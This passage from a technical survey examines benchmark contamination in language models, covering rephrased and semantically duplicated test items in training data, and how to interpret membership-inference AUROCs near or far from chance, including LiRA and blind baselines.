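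In one of their GSM8K examples, Janet sells the duck eggs she does not eat or bake with. In the rephrased version, the ducks "produce" 16 eggs rather than "lay" them, and Janet "consumes" three for her morning meal. The quantities, the order of events and many of the nouns stay the same, so this is a fairly close paraphrase.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training on rephrased versions of the whole test set. For HumanEval, the models are from the CodeLlama family, which is designed for programming.

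| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| MMLU, question and options rephrased | 45.3 | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval, rephrased Python | 32.9 | 67.7 | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Models kept much of the gain even when the test items they trained on were translated. LLaMA2-13B reached 80.9 percent on MMLU after training on Chinese versions of the questions and options. CodeLlama 13B reached 48.2 percent on HumanEval, which uses Python, after training on solutions in C.

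Yang and colleagues' gains on GSM8K are far larger than the 25 points that Tu and colleagues found with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues trained much more intensively on the test material, for example making 16 passes over the rephrased MMLU questions. They also rephrased every item, so they had no unseen half for comparison. Their results show that training on paraphrases can raise a score, but not how much of the rise was specific to the rephrased items.

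They then searched public training data for rephrased test items by retrieving the training texts most similar to each item and asking GPT-4 whether any was a rephrasing. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises that an OpenAI model generated, they found rephrased versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. This could have happened unintentionally, since a model asked to invent exercises may reproduce familiar ones. They also found that 79 of the 5,000 test problems in the MATH benchmark had a rephrased counterpart in the benchmark's own training set.

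### Semantic duplicates in a real training corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues extended this kind of search to Olmo 3. They embedded a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 GB of text. For each benchmark item, they retrieved the training texts with the most similar embeddings. A language model judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the item, and a stronger model checked the matches it accepted.

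One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The search found a training text with a function that did this using a different algorithm and different variable names. Such tasks are common in ordinary programming, which helps explain why every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate.

Spiesberger and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. They searched only 1 percent of the pretraining data. Among pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, the first judge missed 16.5 percent for MBPP and 30.4 percent for CodeForces.

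False positives also matter, because the headline figure counts an item as duplicated if any one of its candidates passes. The first judge accepted up to 5.5 percent of pairs that people had labelled as non-duplicates. The second check should have lowered that rate, but even if only 1 in 200 unrelated pairs passed, with 100 candidates per item, 39 percent of items would have at least one false duplicate.

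This is not a serious problem for MBPP, where the closest match was already a duplicate for about 90 percent of items. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28 percent of items, and the figure rose to 76 percent when the search included the 100 closest matches. The CodeForces estimate is therefore more exposed to false positives.

The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, an error its developers have since fixed. Many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles in the fine-tuning experiment were therefore not new to the model.

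MuSR allows a cleaner experiment because Spiesberger and colleagues found nothing like its problems in the data they searched. They used its murder mysteries, long stories in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. A generator builds each story from a tree of facts, so the researchers could make semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree or by changing branches that do not affect the solution.

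The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent. The related benchmark is TrueDetective for MuSR and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR, all inessential branches changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
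| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Every mystery in MuSR has the same kind of structure, with a means, a motive and an opportunity. A model that learns to check for these in half of the stories can do the same in the others, which may be why the whole gain on MuSR was shared.

The MBPP rows contain corrections to two of the gains tabulated earlier. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half by 2.4 points, not 9, and training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the seen half by 8.7 points, not 2. The gain from exact copies was therefore mostly specific to the copied items, while the gain from semantic duplicates was mostly shared between the two halves, much as in Tu and colleagues' experiment with GSM8K.

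MBPP is also the exception to the finding that gains did not extend to related benchmarks. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval by nearly 12 points, more than on MBPP itself. Practising varied solutions to simple Python tasks may have improved the model's programming more broadly, but the sample is small and the gain is only a little over two standard errors.

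The experiment with a realistic rate of duplication also needs qualification, because the estimate of 4 in 10,000 training examples is a rate per test item. Spiesberger and colleagues made four duplicates of each of the 125 stories in the seen half, so duplicates made up 500 of 10,000 examples, or 5 percent of the data.

The contaminated Olmo 3 model's 11.4-point advantage on unseen stories appeared only late in training. After five passes, it had no detectable advantage over the clean model, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. The evidence from the two Qwen models is firmer. After ten passes, the contaminated versions led the clean ones by 9.9 and 11.4 points on unseen stories, and both leads were already significant after five.

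Neither Spiesberger and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran likelihood tests on their models. Their experiments show that training on similar items can raise benchmark scores, sometimes by no more for items that had duplicates in the training data than for items that didn't. They don't show what AUROC perplexity or Min-k Prob would have had on these models.

### Contamination or legitimate preparation?

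Researchers disagree about whether a gain from similar items is a fault. Yang and colleagues found a pair of similar problems in GSM8K. The test problem is about Emil, who at 24 will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The training problem asks the same question about Diane, who will be 30, and two other people. They worried that a model trained on problems this close to the test might learn solution patterns that do not generalise, but they left open whether to call this contamination.

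In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on test data, which they consider wrong, from "training on the test task", which covers any use of knowledge about an evaluation to shape training. For example, a developer might include question-and-answer data in pretraining or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes different models' scores hard to compare.

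To measure the effect, they evaluated 56 models that had not been through a separate fine-tuning stage. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the difference was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

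Leaked test questions could also have given the newer models an advantage, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers usually score these by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had almost no advantage under this scoring. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so memorising them can't explain why the lead depended on the format. Newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

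This is good evidence that task-specific training can account for the differences between older and newer models. It does not show that the newer models' developers had these benchmarks in mind, because broader improvements in training data could also have supplied what the older models lacked.

Tu and colleagues take the stricter view that a score no longer reflects a model's real ability once the model has trained on data with the benchmark's distribution. This definition is broad enough to cover their GSM-ii results, even though none of the training texts came from the GSM-ii problems. For someone who evaluates the model on that half alone, the paraphrases are 657 other school maths problems, much like the ones GSM8K's creators supply for training, and many researchers would call training on them ordinary preparation.

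The evaluation on GSM-i is different because GPT-4 made the paraphrases from the test items themselves. Developers do treat training on such paraphrases as a risk. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 benchmark items, checking for close paraphrases as well as shared wording. This kind of check is meant to catch overlap with particular test items, and would not normally flag a new task of the same general type.

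Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the strongest argument for the permissive view. Developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training, and a model that does those tasks well is useful even if it has learned little that carries over to unfamiliar ones. They reply that developers should then disclose that the test items resemble the training data, because readers normally take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model handles new kinds of problems.

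How to interpret the gain depends on what the score is supposed to measure, as with Olmo 2's use of GSM8K training problems. Readers who treat GSM8K as evidence of general reasoning need to know whether the gain extends to other tests. The experimental results are mixed. Training on MBPP duplicates may have helped with HumanEval, but training on five copies of GSM8K paraphrases lowered scores on other maths benchmarks.

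Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores. Nobody then needs to detect what a model trained on, which they assume is not reliably possible. They compare task-specific training to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

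The remedy requires enough suitable training data and the ability to fine-tune every model in the comparison, but outsiders often can't fine-tune commercial models. Equal preparation makes it fairer to rank models on GSM8K, but the scores still don't show how well any of them would reason about problems unlike those in GSM8K, which an auditor may want to know.

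## What does an AUROC near 50 percent tell us?

Auditors of a commercial model usually can't retrain it or read its training data, so they rely on how it scores benchmark items. Suppose an auditor compares suspect items with items the model can't have seen and gets an AUROC of 51 percent. This means only that one score, for one model and one set of items, ranked suspect items above unseen ones about as often as below them. The AUROC doesn't measure how much of the benchmark the model saw, or how much similar training material raised its benchmark score.

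Shihab and colleagues describe an extreme case in which exposure doesn't change the distribution of scores at all, so a clean model and a contaminated one would give the same results. For any test built on those scores, the false positive rate and the share of contaminated cases it misses then add up to 100 percent, however many items the tester collects.

An AUROC near 50 percent could have at least six explanations. The model may not have seen the items. Training may have raised both groups' scores equally. The trace left by training may be too weak to detect in a sample of this size, or some supposed non-members may have been in the training data. Opposite effects in different subgroups may cancel, or the score may miss a difference that another score would find. Before choosing among these, a tester needs to know how much chance alone could have changed the AUROC.

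### How far can chance move the figure?

If the two groups' scores follow the same distribution and all items are independent, the standard error of the AUROC is

SE = √( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀) )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. The formula comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which counts the same pairwise wins as the AUROC. For two groups of n items each, the variance simplifies to (2n + 1)/(12n²), as Huang and Huang (2023) show in *Computation of the distribution of model accuracy statistics in machine learning*. This is roughly 1/(6n), so halving the error takes four times as many items.

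The table gives the standard error in percentage points for several group sizes. The last column is the true AUROC that a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect about four times out of five.

| Items per group | Standard error | Range of 95% of chance results | Detectable AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.7 | 29.0–71.0 | 75% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 42.0–58.0 | 60% |
| 657 | 1.6 | 46.9–53.1 | 54% |
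| 1,000 | 1.3 | 47.5–52.5 | 53% |

The first row applies to a researcher who trains a model on half of a 30-problem maths contest and holds out the other half. The researcher can conclude very little from an AUROC of 50 percent in that experiment. In Hubble, four copies of an MMLU question in the pretraining data gave an AUROC of 63 percent, an effect that an experiment with 15 items per group would usually miss. A single copy gave 53 percent, which would take about 1,150 items per group to detect four times out of five.

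With fewer than about 20 items per group, the bell-curve approximation behind these ranges becomes rough. A tester can instead shuffle the group labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels give an AUROC at least as far from 50 percent as the observed one.

The formula also requires independent items. If one version of a problem is easy for the model, reworded versions probably will be too, so ten versions do not count as ten items. Shihab and colleagues therefore count clusters of items that share a source, and treat repeated samples from the same item as a single outcome.

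### The same items in both groups

The formula does not fit a comparison like Tu and colleagues', which uses the same items as both positives (scored by the contaminated model) and negatives (scored by the clean one). A hard item tends to get a low likelihood from both models, so chance variation in which items are in the benchmark affects both groups in much the same way.

If the scores have the same distribution under both models, the standard error for n paired items is approximately

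SE = √( (1 − ρ) / (6n) )

where ρ is the rank correlation between an item's two scores. With 657 items and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.5 points, not 1.6. The choice of items is therefore an even less likely explanation for Tu and colleagues' very low AUROCs than the unpaired formula suggests. In practice, a tester can resample the items many times, always keeping an item's two scores together, and see how much the AUROC varies.

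A similar problem arises when researchers compare two detectors on the same items. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains that the two AUROCs are dependent because they share the same cases. If each has a standard error of 1.6 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point. Treating the errors as independent would give about 2.3 points, which could hide a real difference between the detectors. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes DeLong's test, which estimates this dependence from the data.

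### Telling the explanations apart

**No exposure** is the simplest explanation. To support it, the tester has to show that the same procedure would have found exposure if there had been any. Fu and colleagues' results partly show this. Their perplexity test scored near 50 percent on pretraining text but 99.4 percent on one fine-tuning dataset, so their code evidently worked. But this doesn't show that the test could have detected one or two exposures during pretraining, which leave a much weaker trace. Where developers have published the training data, searching it is more direct.

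A shared gain improves predictions on seen and unseen items equally, so it leaves the within-model AUROC at 50 percent. Fu and colleagues suspect that this happens in pretraining, where models may learn the distribution of the data without memorising individual texts. They note that such a model could do artificially well on a benchmark without any membership test flagging it. That is plausible, but their AUROCs can't confirm it, because a model that had learned nothing from those texts would also score 50 percent. To distinguish the two cases, a tester needs to compare the suspect model with a closely matched clean model and check whether the suspect model predicts nearly all of the unseen items better.

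**A weak trace** becomes a less likely explanation for an AUROC near 50 percent as the sample grows. With 657 independent items per group and an AUROC of 50 percent, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 53 percent. In the bell-curve illustration, this limits the item-specific gain to about a tenth of the ordinary variation between items. The tester can also train an open model on one, four and sixteen copies of the items to see how many copies the test needs to work.

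**Exposed non-members** pull the AUROC towards 50 even when the test works well. Let A be the AUROC the test would have against items the model truly never saw, and let q be the share of supposed non-members that are as familiar to the model as the members. The measured value is then

AUROC = 50 + (1 − q) × (A − 50)

A test with a true AUROC of 80 percent would measure 65 if half of the non-members were exposed, and 53 if nine-tenths were.

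This problem seems to be common in some kinds of text, and searching the training data for shared wording can reveal it. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues built OLMo-Detect, they left out arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code called Algebraic Stack because no candidate non-member from either source passed their overlap filter. Fu and colleagues got their AUROCs of 47 to 54 percent for Olmo 2 on two parts of Algebraic Stack, so exposed non-members may explain some of those results.

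A search for shared wording will not find paraphrases. If every problem in a benchmark has a semantic duplicate in the training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for MBPP, the held-out half is not a clean comparison group for in-distribution contamination. Newly written items avoid this, although they may differ from the old ones in other ways.

**Opposite effects in subgroups can cancel out.** Suppose exposure makes half of the members look more familiar than the non-members, with an AUROC of 80 percent, and the other half less familiar, with an AUROC of 20 percent. The AUROC for all members is then 50 percent. Tu and colleagues trained one model on the original GSM-i items. With that model, Min-k Prob had an AUROC of 91.7 percent on the originals and 14.7 percent on the paraphrases. If the clean model scored both sets alike, a test set with equal numbers of each would have an AUROC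 of about 53 percent, even though training had strongly affected both halves.

The remedy is to group the items, for example by source, length or number of exposures, and compute the AUROC for each group. The tester should choose the groups beforehand, because among twenty arbitrary groups, on average one will have an AUROC that differs from 50 percent at the 5 percent significance level by chance.

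**The score can miss the difference.** Zlib had an AUROC of 50.1 percent on the same model and items for which Min-k Prob had 91.7 percent. The model had trained on those exact items, so zlib missed real contamination. Running several scores can reveal such cases, but only if the tester accounts for the greater chance that one of them will do well by luck.

### Equal averages with different spreads

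Exposure could also change how widely scores vary without changing their average. Suppose non-members have an average log-probability of −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and members have the same average with a standard deviation of 0.4. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's score follows a bell curve centred on zero, so the AUROC is exactly 50 percent.

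The scores still contain a lot of information about membership. A score of −0.6 is one standard deviation above average for members but two for non-members, so about 15.9 percent of members and 2.3 percent of non-members score higher. With equal numbers of both, about seven in eight items above −0.6 are members. If the tester ranks items by their distance from −1.0, the AUROC rises to about 70 percent.

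Training could plausibly have this effect if it made some items easier to predict and others harder, for instance those whose wording differed from that of a similar training text.

Silva-Fortes, Amaral Turkman and Sousa (2012), in *Arrow plot*, looked for such patterns in the activity of 4,026 genes, comparing 14 samples of healthy blood cells with 20 samples of lymphoma, a cancer. A gene that is unusually active in one subtype of the cancer and unusually inactive in another can have an AUROC near 50 percent, so they also measured how much each gene's healthy and cancer distributions overlapped. They found 20 genes with AUROCs between 40 and 60 percent but an overlap below 50 percent, including one with an AUROC of 50.0 percent. This is not strong evidence about any one gene, because the standard error is about 10 points with so few samples, and a search through thousands of genes will turn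 up some odd patterns by luck.

Their method is still useful for likelihood tests. Plotting the two sets of scores would reveal unequal spreads or subgroups whose differences cancel out. The full ROC curve would also reveal them, because in such cases it crosses the diagonal instead of running along it.

### A few members that stand out completely

In another case, the model has memorised only a few items. Suppose that 5 percent of members score higher than every non-member, and the remaining 95 percent have the same distribution of scores as the non-members. The AUROC is

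0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 50 = 52.5 percent

With 657 items per group, this AUROC is about 1.6 standard errors above chance, so it would not be significant under a conventional test. Yet the 33 highest scores all belong to members. If the scores were unrelated to membership, the probability of this would be less than one in eight billion.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to argue against relying on averages. One attack always correctly determines whether a person's data was used in training for a known 0.1 percent of people, and guesses at random for everyone else. Another is right 50.05 percent of the time for everyone. Both have the same overall accuracy, but only the first gives an attacker reliable information about particular people.

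They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This is the share of members a test catches when it wrongly flags at most, say, 0.1 percent of non-members. In the example with 5 percent of memorised items, the test catches about 5 percent of members with no false alarms, while random guessing would catch none.

Good average performance can also hide a failure at low false positive rates. Carlini, Chien and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and tried to recognise them by their low loss. The attack was about 60 percent accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. But among the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48 percent were members, while the 1 percent with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack was good at recognising pictures the model had not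 seen, but it caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

The size of the benchmark limits how low a false positive rate a tester can measure. With 657 non-members, one false alarm is a rate of 0.15 percent, and even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5 percent. With 15 non-members, one false alarm is a rate of 6.7 percent, so the measure is of little use for a 30-problem contest.

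*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) objects that the measure ignores how rare members usually are. Suppose a test catches 5 percent of members and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of non-members. If half of all candidates are members, 91 percent of the flagged items are members, but if only one candidate in a thousand is a member, that figure falls to about 1 percent. The objection matters when searching a large collection of documents, but it is harder to apply to benchmarks. A leaked benchmark file may contain every item, so the share of members could be close to zero or 100 percent.

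If training improves the model equally on seen and unseen items, using a low false positive rate does not help, because any threshold catches the same share of both.

### How much could stronger tests find?

Some of the near-chance results on pretraining data might be due to crude scores. Carlini, Chien and colleagues developed a much stronger test called LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which estimates the difficulty of each item directly:

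1. Train many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of the models see the item.
2. Record the item's loss under every reference model.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that saw the item and another to the losses from models that did not.
4. Find the item's loss under the audited model, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

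A ratio above 1 is evidence of membership. Suppose an item's loss averages 2.0 in models trained on it and 2.1 in models not trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If its loss under the audited model is 2.02, the ratio is about 3.3.

A perplexity test would have to detect this gain of 0.1 among much larger differences in difficulty between items. If the standard deviation between items is 0.4, its AUROC is 57 percent. LiRA compares the item only with itself, so only the variation of 0.05 between training runs matters. If every item behaved like this one, LiRA's AUROC would be about 92 percent.

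Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA on language models at a larger scale than anyone had before, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (also titled *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*). They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text from the public C4 dataset. For each experiment, they drew every model's training set at random from a pool twice as large, so the members and non-members came from the same distribution.

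In the main experiment, each model was trained for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows LiRA's AUROC with 128 reference models.

| Parameters in the audited model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 85 million | 69.9% |
| 140 million | 68.3% |
| 302 million | 68.9% |
| 489 million | 54.7% |
| 604 million | 65.4% |
| 1,018 million | 55.3% |

LiRA clearly beat chance, which suggests that a single pass leaves more of a trace than the simpler tests usually detect. But its AUROC stayed below 70 percent at every model size. More reference models would probably not have changed this, because doubling them from 128 to 256 raised the 140-million-parameter model's AUROC by only 0.2 percent in relative terms. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results across sizes, and it is unclear why the results differed.

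The choice of score mattered even for this test. For the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA's AUROC was 67.8 percent when it used the loss and 57.6 percent when it used the average of the model's logits, the raw outputs it converts into probabilities. A researcher who tried only the logits would have underestimated how much information the model revealed.

Near-copies among the non-members were probably not the main problem here. Deduplicating C4 lowered the AUROC only from 68.3 to 68.0 percent, though it removed just 4 percent of the texts.

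Repetition made a much larger difference. Over ten passes through about 7 million texts, the AUROC rose from 57.3 to 79.7 percent. With only about 524,000 texts, it rose from 60.4 percent after one pass to 86.4 after two and 94.4 after three, and it approached 100 after thirteen. In a separate experiment with only about 1 million texts, the AUROC was 75.3 percent after a single pass. The 70 percent limit therefore applies to models trained as in the main experiment, with one pass over about 20 tokens of web text per parameter. It does not apply to benchmark items in general, since perplexity reached an AUROC of 98 percent on GSM8K problems in the larger Olmo 2 models.

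LiRA's predictions for individual texts were also unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be members, only 713 were. Its probability of correctly identifying a given member had an average standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across audited models, so retraining with a different random selection of texts could easily reverse a prediction. Texts from late in training were easier to identify than early ones, and longer texts were often easier than shorter ones. A short benchmark item that appeared once near the start of training is therefore especially hard to detect.

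*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that LiRA's overall ranking is informative but its most extreme scores are unstable. It recommends using LiRA to rank items and advises against using a single run to identify a small set of items as certain members. Any true positive rate at a very low false positive rate depends on those extreme scores, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

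Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. This bound is a reasonable practical guide but not a proven limit, because LiRA reduced each text to a single average, and a test that used the individual token probabilities might detect more. Most auditors also cannot use LiRA on a commercial model, because they would have to train dozens of comparable models on similar data.

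Even a perfect version of LiRA would not detect in-distribution contamination unless the item itself was in the training data. The reference models all train on random selections from the same pool, so those that did not see the item still saw plenty of similar texts. These texts lower the item's loss in both groups of reference models, so the ratio reflects only what seeing the item itself added. Better membership tests can miss fewer weak traces of the exact item, but they still do not measure whether the model trained on similar texts.

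### What to report with a chance-level AUROC

Shihab and colleagues argue that a negative result is interpretable only alongside evidence of what the audit could have detected. For an AUROC near 50 percent, a useful report would include:

- **A confidence interval and the number of independent items in each group.** If the same items appear in both groups, the interval has to allow for the pairing. Intervals based on items also leave out differences between training runs, so experimenters should repeat the training with several random seeds where they can afford to.
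- **The direction of the score, fixed in advance.** The report should state whether a high or a low value counts as evidence of exposure. Otherwise readers can't tell whether an AUROC of 45 percent is a slight reversal or a slight success.
- **The true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate**, with the actual numbers of members caught and non-members wrongly flagged.
- **A positive control**, which means running the same test on a model that the tester has deliberately contaminated. This model should resemble the audited one in size and training, and should have seen the items about as often as a real leak would plausibly involve. A test that detects thirty exposures in a small fine-tuned model may still miss one exposure in a large pretrained one. Auditors of closed models usually can't build a close match, and should say so.
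- **Separate positive controls for exact and paraphrased exposure.** When Tu and colleagues scored the original GSM-i items, perplexity had an AUROC of 57.7 percent for the model trained on those items and 20.2 percent for the model trained on paraphrases of them. An auditor who had checked the test only on exact copies would have expected contamination to raise the AUROC, and would have taken the second model for a clean one.

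## When does a high AUROC not show exposure?

A high AUROC shows that a score tends to rank one group of texts above another. This may be because the model trained on the first group, or because those texts are older, simpler or more conventionally written. Such a difference between members and non-members is called a distribution shift, and it can give a likelihood test a high AUROC even if the model memorised nothing.

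To cover this case, the bell-curve formula for a within-model comparison needs one more term. Let Δ be how much more predictable the members would be, on average, if the model had trained on none of the texts in either group. With s as the item-specific gain and σ as the spread between items,

AUROC = Φ( (Δ + s) / (σ√2) )

If the spread is 0.4, a Δ of 0.4 with no item-specific gain gives an AUROC of 76 percent, and so does an item-specific gain of 0.4 with no Δ.

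Fu and colleagues compared seen texts from one part of the Pile with unseen texts from another. Perplexity had a high AUROC when the seen texts came from a part that was easy to predict, and a low one when they came from a part that was hard to predict. When the seen and unseen texts came from the same part, the AUROC was close to 50 percent. The results therefore depended on which parts were compared and hardly at all on whether the model had seen the texts.

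### WikiMIA and the date of a text

Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced Min-k Prob together with WikiMIA, a test set for models trained between 2017 and 2023. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. The non-member labels are reliable because a model can't have read about an event that hadn't happened when it was trained. Min-k Prob reached an AUROC of 74 percent on WikiMIA with LLaMA-30B, and Min-K%++ later reached 84 percent.

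But the two groups also differ in content because of their dates. A page about a 2014 election mentions people and parties that appear in many other texts from the time, so a model may predict the page well without having trained on it. A page about a 2023 election contains names and results the model has never encountered.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* tested the influence of dates using arXiv papers. It kept the members the same and took the non-members from later and later periods. The tests separated the two groups better as the gap in dates widened. Since the non-members were unseen in every period, membership can't explain the improvement.

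### Predicting membership without the model

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well one could separate members from non-members without consulting a model. On the WikiMIA test set, their simplest method finds the latest date mentioned in a text and predicts "member" if that date is before 2023. This caught 52 percent of members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of non-members. The best published attack caught 43 percent at the same false positive rate.

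They then trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. They used 80 percent of the texts for training and the rest for testing, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising individual texts. It correctly identified 95 percent of WikiMIA's members. The table compares blind baselines with the best published attacks on five text collections, in percent.

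| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | AUROC | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8 | 55.1 |

The blind classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled members and non-members, which most attacks do not use, so their success doesn't prove that the attacks relied on the same clues. On BookMIA, the blind AUROC fell to 80.3 percent, below the best attack's 88.0, when Das and colleagues made sure that no author's books appeared in both the classifier's training set and its test set. But if a classifier can reach 80 percent without the model, nobody can tell how much of the attack's 88 percent reflects what the model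 had seen.

A high AUROC may not show exposure even when members and non-members are matched on obvious features. In the Project Gutenberg set, all the books were first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its website later. By then it had changed the links in its standard preface from ".htm" to ".html", and a blind baseline could use such details. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, they still identified 16.6 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

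Measuring performance at a low false positive rate doesn't solve the problem either. Das and colleagues examined a collection with all arXiv papers from before March 2023 as members and papers from that month as non-members. They predicted "member" for any paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later. This identified 10.6 percent of members with no false positives, because old papers are easy to recognise.

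Meeus, Shilov and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 99 percent on WikiMIA, where the most useful words included "2014" and "2023". It still reached about 60 percent on newer collections of arXiv abstracts and Stack Exchange posts. They found that researchers had evaluated at least ten new attacks on data of this kind, and they argue that neither the reported AUROCs nor the rankings of the attacks are reliable.

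### A shift can also hide exposure

The deliberately mismatched version of OLMo-Detect shows that distribution shift doesn't always inflate the AUROC, so testers can't treat published figures as upper bounds. To build this version, Shi, Xiang and colleagues kept the non-members from their matched benchmark but chose new members at random from Olmo 2's training data. They still required equal numbers of texts and nearly equal numbers of tokens, but no longer matched quality, date or vocabulary.

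The table shows AUROCs for OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about maths. They are percentages averaged over model sizes, and the last column adds the change to the matched figure.

| Test | Matched | Change | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53 | +29 | About 82 |
| Min-k Prob | 56 | +23 | About 79 |
| Zlib | 59 | −31 | About 28 |
| Lowercase | 60 | −30 | About 30 |

On the mismatched pages, a tester using perplexity would conclude that exposure was easy to detect, but a tester using zlib would conclude that the seen pages looked less familiar than the unseen ones.

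The zlib result is probably partly due to length. The new members had lower perplexity than the non-members, so the zlib test could reverse the order only if many of them compressed to far fewer bytes. The two groups have the same total length, but one could still contain many short pages and a few very long ones. Length would not explain why the lowercase test also reversed.

None of the four tests always erred in the same direction, either. Across seven kinds of data, the shift significantly raised perplexity's AUROC on four and lowered it on two. It raised zlib's AUROC on two and lowered it on two.

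In the formula, a shift hides exposure when Δ is negative. If seen items have an item-specific gain of 0.4 but would otherwise have been 0.4 harder to predict than unseen items, the AUROC is 50 percent. A mismatched comparison group could therefore also explain a chance-level result.

### Old test sets and new questions

To check whether a model was trained on a benchmark, an auditor needs some items that the model can't have seen. Newly written questions meet that need, but comparing them with the old test set has the same weakness as WikiMIA.

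Suppose the auditor compares GSM8K's test problems with a thousand new ones and gets an AUROC of 70 percent. The model may have trained on GSM8K, but the new problems may also be harder to predict because their writers used longer sentences, less common names or more elaborate stories. If the writers used a plainer style than GSM8K's, the bias would lower the AUROC instead.

Matching the groups on how hard the problems are to solve may not match their perplexities, because a simple sum about an unusual hobby can have a high perplexity and a difficult problem in a standard format can have a low one. A bag-of-words classifier may also miss this difference because it ignores word order. Meeus and colleagues therefore treat a blind AUROC as a lower bound on the shift. A high value shows that the groups differ, but a value near 50 percent doesn't show that they are alike.

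The auditor could also score both sets with a model whose training ended before GSM8K came out. If that model also gives an AUROC of 70 percent, the difference is probably in the questions. This check is imperfect because different things may be difficult for an older model.

Using a benchmark's own training and test portions avoids the gap in dates, but the two portions can differ in difficulty or style. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) suspect that such differences caused false alarms on MMLU and the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP.

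### Random splits

The most direct remedy is to choose at random which texts a model trains on, so that members and non-members differ only by chance. In their own audits, Shihab and colleagues at first drew members and non-members from different corpora, and a classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 95 percent. When they instead split a single corpus at random and continued training a model on one half, the text-only AUROC fell to between 48 and 54 percent.

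A blind AUROC near 50 percent also needs a confidence interval. For one of Shihab and colleagues' random splits, the upper limit was 57.9 percent, so the halves could still have differed modestly. In a later round, they required an upper limit of at most 55 percent, and 9 of 12 comparisons passed.

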